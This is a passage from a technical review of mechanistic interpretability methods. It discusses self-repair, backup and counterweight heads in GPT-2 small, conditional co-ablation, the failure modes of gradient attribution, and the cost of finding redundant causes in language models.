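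The half doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would predict them fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this and found that adding a quadratic term cut the line's squared error to about a sixth. They therefore claim only that a line is a good first approximation between −1 and 1. Beyond −1, the responses level off.

Another weakness is that each measurement is an average over hundreds of statement pairs. If a backup switched on suddenly for each pair, but at different doses spread evenly between 1 and −1, its average contribution would still rise in a straight line. Plotting the response for each pair would reveal any sudden switches.

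The contributions in the intact run are better evidence than the shape of the line. A dormant backup should contribute nothing before the ablation, but the main counterweights in all four models clearly count against the right verdict. Normalisation is also an unlikely explanation, because it accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes that Ahmad and colleagues checked.

The model's weights also partly predicted the size of a slope. The more closely a direction's input weights matched the core's output, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This suggests that the connection exists before anyone intervenes. But a dormant backup would also need such a connection to detect that the core had failed, so the correlation does not favour counterweights over backups.

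### Where ordinary ablations fall on the scale

Any value that a researcher substitutes for the core's activation corresponds to some dose. If the substitute is v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 4 on a statement and 2 on its partner, so that m = 3 and Δ = −2. Replacing the activation with 3 gives a dose of 0, but replacing it with zero gives 2 × 3/(−2) = −3. Zero ablation would then remove the neuron's information and also push its activation well past its value for the opposite verdict, into the range where the law no longer holds.

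Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the researcher averages over equal numbers of true and false statements, but the dose for a single pair can be extreme when the two activations are close together. An activation from a randomly chosen statement gives a dose near 1 if that statement has the same truth value and near −1 if it has the opposite one. Two studies of the same component can therefore disagree because they used different doses. Differences in dose may also explain some of the token-to-token variation that Rushing and Nanda observed, since they too drew replacement activations from random text.

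### The name movers again

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. They used L9H6 and L9H9 as the core and moved each head's output towards its output on a sentence with the two names swapped. They then measured ten heads in later layers on 300 sentence pairs.

| Head | Role according to Wang and colleagues | Slope γ | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
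| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| L11H2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| L10H2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| L11H6 | Not in their circuit | −0.058 | Yes |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| L11H9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
| L10H1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

All seven heads that follow the law have negative slopes, so Ahmad and colleagues classify them as counterweights. They conclude that the backup behaviour in this task is the release of connections that were already active. They list L11H6 as a backup, but it is not one of the eight that Wang and colleagues named.

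The evidence for this conclusion is strongest for L10H7, which opposes the correct name in the intact run and has a slope seven times as steep as any other. The seven slopes add up to roughly 1.25, and L10H7 accounts for 71% of that total. This agrees with McDougall's account of the head. The response of L11H10, the other negative name mover, was curved at first but became linear once Ahmad and colleagues controlled L10H7 along with the core.

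The word "counterweight" is misleading for the backup heads because it refers only to the slope. L10H0 also counts as a counterweight, although it is one of the three heads that normally supply the right name. Suppose a head has own = 0.3 and γ = −0.1. It contributes 0.2 in the intact run and 0.3 when the core is neutral, so it supports the answer in both cases, and more strongly after the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues report slopes for these heads without the values of own, so the table does not show which heads ever opposed the right name.

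L10H2 is probably closer to a backup than to an opponent, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that it helps slightly in the intact model and much more without the name movers.

Only four of Wang's eight backup heads also follow the law in the experiment. Of the other four, L10H1 and L10H6 barely respond to the core. L9H0 and L9H7 are in the same layer as the core, so changing the core cannot affect them.

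### Counterweights, backups and second sufficient causes

A component that opposes the answer in the intact run and opposes it less after an ablation is neither a dormant backup, since it was already active, nor a second sufficient cause, since it was working against the answer. The effect is similar when one person pushes a car forward and another resists from the front, pushing back harder the harder the first one pushes. If the first person stops, the second does too, so the net forward force falls by less than the first person was supplying, even though nobody has taken over the pushing.

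Mueller's concern about missed causes applies to a dormant backup, which is a further cause that a search might miss. A counterweight makes the ablated component look less important than its direct contribution would suggest, but it does not add another cause of the answer. If researchers count every case of self-repair as redundancy, they will overestimate how many spare causes a model has.

Let A be the component that a researcher ablates, and B a later component whose role is unclear. A few runs can separate the three readings:

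| Reading of B | Contribution of B in the intact run | Remove B alone | Remove A with B frozen | Remove A and let B respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | About zero | No change | Answer disappears | Answer survives |
| Counterweight | Negative | Margin rises | Margin falls by A's full contribution | Margin falls by less |
| Second sufficient cause | Enough for the answer | Little or no change | Answer survives | Answer survives |

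As in the five-part test, freezing identifies a second sufficient cause. Removing B alone shows whether B is a counterweight or a dormant backup, because the margin rises only if B was opposing the answer.

Components like L10H2 fall between these readings, because they give a little support in the intact run and much more after an ablation. Researchers would need to vary the dose for these components on each prompt separately, to see whether the support grows steadily or jumps at a threshold. They would also need to report *own* as well as γ.

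Ahmad and colleagues have not ruled out real backups. Their main experiments cover one task and read the verdict at a single token, and they chose the 81 directions for their connection to words about truth. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is therefore weak evidence about components in general. They also state that their account would not describe a component that has almost no connection to the core in the intact run and becomes active only after an ablation.

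## How many causes are missed and how they can be recovered

Measuring recall requires a complete list of the true causes, which nobody has for a trained language model. Researchers can't compile one with the method they are testing, because the list would omit whatever the method misses. The nearest substitute is the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues identified eight backup heads that ordinary ablation tends to overlook.

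Gong and colleagues treated these eight heads as the correct answers in a test of several ranking methods. They set aside the three name movers, ranked the other 141 heads by each method, and checked how high each method placed the backups.

### An incomplete answer key

Ablating these heads one at a time understates their combined effect. Setting the three name movers to zero lowered the average margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the backups as well lowered it by 1.9 times the sum of the eleven heads' separate effects.

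| Heads removed | Sum of single effects on the margin | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group looks redundant when tested alone, since each group's joint effect is slightly smaller than the sum of its members' individual effects. The redundancy is between the groups. Their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the total effect, and testing each group separately would not have revealed it.

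The eight backups probably don't account for all the missed causes, though. With all eleven heads removed, the model still has a margin of 1.27 and chooses the right name 71% of the time. Removing the name movers also raised the direct contribution of the backups by about 1.1 and that of the remaining 133 heads by about 1.2. Some of the second increase is probably reduced opposition from heads such as L10H7. Even so, a method could rank all eight backups first and still miss other causes.

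### Measuring each head twice

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, needs a primary set S, a group of components that the researcher already knows to be important. It ablates every other component u twice, first in the intact model and then with S removed. The score is the growth in the effect:

score(u) = E(u, with S removed) − E(u, with S intact)

E measures how much ablating u changes the model's predictions. It is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Suppose there are two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If ablating u lowers the first logit by 1 and leaves the second alone, E is 0.16. If the same ablation lowers the first logit by 2 once S is removed, E is 0.64, and the score is the difference, 0.48. Shifting every logit equally gives an E of zero because it doesn't change the probabilities.

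The score rises when a head's effect grows in size, whether that effect is positive or negative, which helps separate backups from counterweights. L10H7, for example, has a smaller effect on the margin once the name movers are gone, so this kind of score should rank it low. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by the change in their direct contribution to the margin, and that ranking repeatedly put L10H7 among the top eight.

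They report each ranking's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking has an expected AUC of 0.5.

| Measurement | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Intact | 0.581 |
| Ablation with zeros | Intact | 0.603 |
| AtP\*, a gradient method | Intact | 0.665 |
| Ablation with averages | Intact | 0.753 |
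| Ablation with zeros | Name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Activity that varies with the name movers' activity | Intact | 0.93 |
| Growth in the effect of ablation | Both | 0.941 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

Gong and colleagues compare their 0.941 with 0.665, the best result from standard attribution methods on the intact model. The table shows that the backups are easier to find in the intact model than this comparison suggests. Looking for heads that attend to the right name does slightly better than the conditional score. But that requires knowing what the backups do, and attention alone doesn't show that a head affects the answer.

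The conditional ranking has an AUC of 0.941, but its top eight heads include only four of the eight backups, and its top twenty include six. Zero ablation of the intact model puts none of them in the top twenty, so the conditional ranking is still a large improvement. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them puts all eight in the top twenty.

The answer key favours the conditional method, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by observing which heads changed after they removed the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only measurements of the intact model. It contains five heads, three of which are also on the original list. The conditional score reached an AUC of 0.983 on this second list, compared with 0.444 for single ablation, so its advantage does not come only from how Wang and colleagues chose their heads.

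The method depends on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40. Using just one name mover was enough to reach 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the full set reduced the AUC to 0.74.

The evidence from other models is weaker because they have no known set of correct heads to check against. In eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues removed a primary set of four induction heads, along with ten more heads selected by their conditional score. This damaged copying between 1.9 and 22.5 times as much as removing the primary set with ten random heads. The ratio averaged 6.7 across model families, compared with 4.2 for heads selected by single ablation and 6.9 for heads selected by AtP\*. The conditional score does find heads that matter for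 copying, but AtP\* did about as well without using the primary set.

### Why the method needs a known cause

A short proof by Gong and colleagues shows why measurements of single components can fail. Let q be 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is absent, and let a be the activation of a backup. In the intact model, q and a are both 1. The output depends on

q + (1 − q)a

As long as q is 1, the value of a doesn't affect the output, so ablating the backup has no effect and the slope of the output with respect to a is zero. The same is true of a component with no connection to the output. Any score that uses only a component's activation, slope and single ablation effect therefore gives the two the same value if their activations are the same. Ablating the primary set first distinguishes them, because ablating the backup then removes the output, while ablating the unconnected component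 still has no effect.

The formula equals 1 − (1 − q)(1 − a), which stays the same if we swap q and a. It is an OR gate with both inputs on, so it describes the two rocks at least as well as it describes a backup. Removing the primary set alone therefore changes nothing, and single ablations would not give a researcher a primary set to supply.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that finding the primary set is a separate problem. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues had already solved it with path patching. For simultaneous overdetermination in general, it is the main problem. Treating each head in turn as the primary set would amount to ablating every pair of heads. It would also fail if three heads were each sufficient, because removing two would leave the third.

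The heads this method recovered are not overdetermining causes of the full margin either. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze several groups of eight heads at their original outputs. Freezing the documented backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the eight heads most active alongside the name movers lowered it by 1.97, to about 0.3. These results agree with the path patching results of Wang and colleagues and mean that these heads fail the freezing condition of the five-part test.

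### What gradients miss

Ablating components one at a time takes a lot of compute in large models. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The paper studies attribution patching (AtP), which estimates every effect from two forward runs and one backward run. For each component, the method multiplies the change in activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation at the clean run.

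Gradient estimates work badly where the response is flat, or saturated. Suppose an attention weight is σ(4) = 0.982 on the clean prompt and σ(−4) = 0.018 on the corrupted one. The true change is −0.964. The slope at the clean run is only about 0.018, so the gradient estimate for a change of −8 in the input is −0.14. Gradient methods can therefore miss a cause even when it is the only one, although an ordinary ablation would show its effect.

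Kramár and colleagues also found false negatives when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component adds 5 to the output directly and subtracts 4.5 through later layers, its total effect is 0.5. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% gives an estimated total of 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

Their improved method, AtP\*, corrects both errors. To account for changes to attention, it recalculates the softmax exactly and uses slopes only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward runs. To reduce cancellation, it repeats the backward run once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the sizes of the estimates. Gong and colleagues could use only the second correction when they ranked whole heads, so the AUC of 0.665 does not test the first.

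Neither correction is designed to find redundant causes. Kramár and colleagues judge AtP\* by how well it finds the components with the largest effects when patched individually, and they report the compute needed to find all or 90% of them. Patching an overdetermining cause alone has almost no effect, so it isn't among these components. A method could therefore achieve 100% recall by this standard and still miss every case that worries Mueller.

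Integrated gradients, another common correction, averages the slope along a path from a baseline to the clean activations. Take the OR gate 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) and raise x and y together from 0 to 1. The slope for each input is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each receives an attribution of 0.5. But if y stays at 1 while x rises, the slope for x is 0 throughout. Whether the method detects the redundancy therefore depends on which components vary together. Gong and colleagues varied one attention layer at a time, which may be why integrated gradients did so poorly on backups spread over several layers.

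### Redundant attention scores

Gradients can also vanish because two positions in the text carry the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attention head that divides its attention equally between two positions with identical contents. If a researcher ablates the score of one position, the softmax moves all the attention to the other, and the head's output stays the same.

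Let s be the attention weights, and let g be the slope of the model's output with respect to each weight. The slope with respect to the score of position j is

sⱼ × Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where the sum runs over the other positions k. If all the positions with substantial weight have the same g, the differences between them are zero. The slope then nearly vanishes, even if the head would be useless without those positions.

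To correct this, Edin and colleagues flatten the attention weights during the backward run. Suppose three positions have scores of 4, 4 and 0, and only the first two carry useful information, so g is 1, 1 and 0. The formula gives a slope of 0.0045 for the first position. Dividing the scores by 4 before calculating the weights raises this to 0.066, because the third position now has enough weight to provide a contrast. Their full method, GIM, also holds the normalisation divisor fixed and corrects for double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

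Edin and colleagues report that GIM got the best results on a standard benchmark for finding circuits. But that benchmark tests faithfulness, and a faithful circuit can leave out redundant causes. Raising the slopes of two redundant scores also doesn't show that they are redundant, so a researcher would still have to ablate them together to find out.

They describe this as self-repair, but it is closer to the two rocks than to a backup, because both scores are high before anyone intervenes and neither changes when the other is removed. Only the output of the softmax that combines them changes. The head's output is therefore preserved even if we freeze the surviving score. Freezing that score's softmax weight at 0.5 would halve the head's output, but it would also interfere with the step that carries the cause's influence.

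Edin and colleagues report that this happened across all inputs and language models in their experiments. If so, something very like simultaneous overdetermination may be common among attention scores. But the contents of two positions are rarely identical, and the effect here is the output of one head. Further ablations would be needed to show that either score is enough for the model's final answer.

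### Redundant layers in small models

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found strong redundancy in transformers trained to sort or reverse lists of numbers. Each transformer had four layers and 20 components, counting heads and MLPs. Ye ranked the components by how much ablating each one reduced accuracy on longer lists, and separately by the size of the gradient for its weights. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting.

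In the sorting models, many early heads had large gradients but little effect when ablated. Removing one of these components lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8, about 14 times as much. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage expected from the individual results, but the expected damage should be the sum of the single effects, not their average, which would give a smaller ratio.

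Redundancy varied greatly between models trained on the same task, so individual training runs are more informative than the average. In one run, removing these components one at a time raised accuracy slightly on average, while removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero. In another, removing a single component had an average effect of 9 points and removing them together had an effect of only 14, which is less than the sum of the single effects even for a group of two.

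Ye concludes that gradients overstate the importance of these components. The joint ablations suggest that single ablation understated it, since the models could not sort without the group. This doesn't contradict the saturation examples, because Ye measured the gradient for a component's weights, which does not estimate the effect of removing the component. The experiments recorded only whether the whole list was right, and did not test whether any component was sufficient alone. They are good evidence that single ablations can miss important groups, but the models were trained only on these tasks and are not language models.

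### The cost of searching over sets

The direct way to recover missed causes is to ablate components in sets. Chen and colleagues say that testing combinations turns circuit discovery into "an NP problem", and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Testing only small sets takes far less compute. Gong and colleagues ablated each of the 144 heads individually, on 48 prompts, in 2.9 seconds total. At that speed, the 10,296 pairs would take about three and a half minutes, the 487,344 triples less than three hours, and the 17 million sets of four about four days.

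Search time rises quickly with model size. At the measured speed, testing all pairs of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about a day, and testing all triples would take about a year. Searching smaller components also takes longer because there are more of them. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and testing every pair would take about five months.

Mueller considers greedy search a reasonable compromise, but looking for the most damaging ablation at each step fails when each ablation on its own has almost no effect. Deleting harmless heads one at a time, as ACDC does with connections, is more promising because it would leave the last member of each redundant group.

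That last member could serve as the primary set for conditional co-ablation. For a pair of redundant heads in GPT-2 small, an elimination pass and a conditional search would together take roughly 430 runs per prompt, far fewer than testing every pair. Larger groups would need more passes, each starting with the members already found removed. Researchers should try this on toy models first, because an additive cause can also become necessary once enough others have been removed.

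The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the effect of removing each component over many random removal orders. If two components are each sufficient, only the second removal has an effect, so each component receives a value of 1/2. With ten such components, each receives 1/10. Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method by Ghorbani and Zou, applies this kind of averaging to neural networks.

The average does not show how components combine. Two components receive 1/2 each whether they are redundant, both necessary, or additive with equal shares. The value of a redundant component can also become very small in a realistic circuit. Suppose an answer needs at least one member of a redundant pair and 20 other components. Removing one member of the pair destroys the answer only if the other member has already been removed and all 20 other components are still present. This happens in one of every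 462 removal orders, so each member has a value of about 0.002.

Kramár and colleagues also use random subsets, to check whether AtP\* has missed anything important. They patch many random groups of the remaining components and compare the average effect of groups that contain a given component with that of groups that don't. This check assumes that effects roughly add. If two components are redundant, patching one matters only when the other is in the same group, so with groups containing 1% of the components, the difference would be only 1% of the joint effect. Larger groups would increase the difference, but they would also disrupt the behaviour in other ways.

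Varying the inputs takes less computation, because the amount grows only in proportion to the number of prompts. It can separate Mueller's geographical and political detectors, but not components that behave identically on every text. Researchers also have to look at prompts individually, because Kramár and colleagues found components with a large effect on only one prompt, which averaging across prompts would hide.

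| Remedy | Runs per prompt for 144 heads | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 10,296 | Groups of three or more |
| Every triple | 487,344 | Groups of four or more |
| Greedy elimination | 144 per pass | All but one member of each group |
| Conditional co-ablation | 283 with three known heads | Groups with no known member |
| Shapley value | 144 per random order | The kind of interaction, and weak signals |
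| Noising and denoising | 288 | Groups whose members suffice only together |
| Varied inputs | 144 per added prompt, with single ablation | Components that always behave alike |

### Is some lost recall acceptable?

Kramár and colleagues advise researchers to run the random-subset check for missed causes when they need more confidence, but to consider skipping it when false negatives are not a big concern. They also show that finding 90% of the important components can take much less compute than finding all of them, because AtP\* makes few errors.

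Mueller rejects accepting lower recall as a general policy because he suspects that it would bias the sample of causes. He cites Tucker et al. (2022) as evidence that redundancy is common even for abstract phenomena such as syntactic agreement. To establish a bias, researchers would have to compare redundancy across phenomena, using the same components and tests. If redundancy were equally rare in all of them, Mueller's objection would be much weaker. His own view that most parallel causes are additive makes this outcome more likely.

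The 90% figure leaves out causes with no single effect, so it does not establish how many causes are missed overall. How much the missed causes matter depends on the purpose of the search. Someone who wants to steer a model needs only one component that reliably changes its behaviour. Someone who claims to have removed a behaviour needs to have found every component sufficient for it, and Gong and colleagues warn that self-repair can make such claims false. If ten components are each sufficient for a behaviour, a search with 90% recall finds nine of them, and the tenth still produces the behaviour after those nine are removed.
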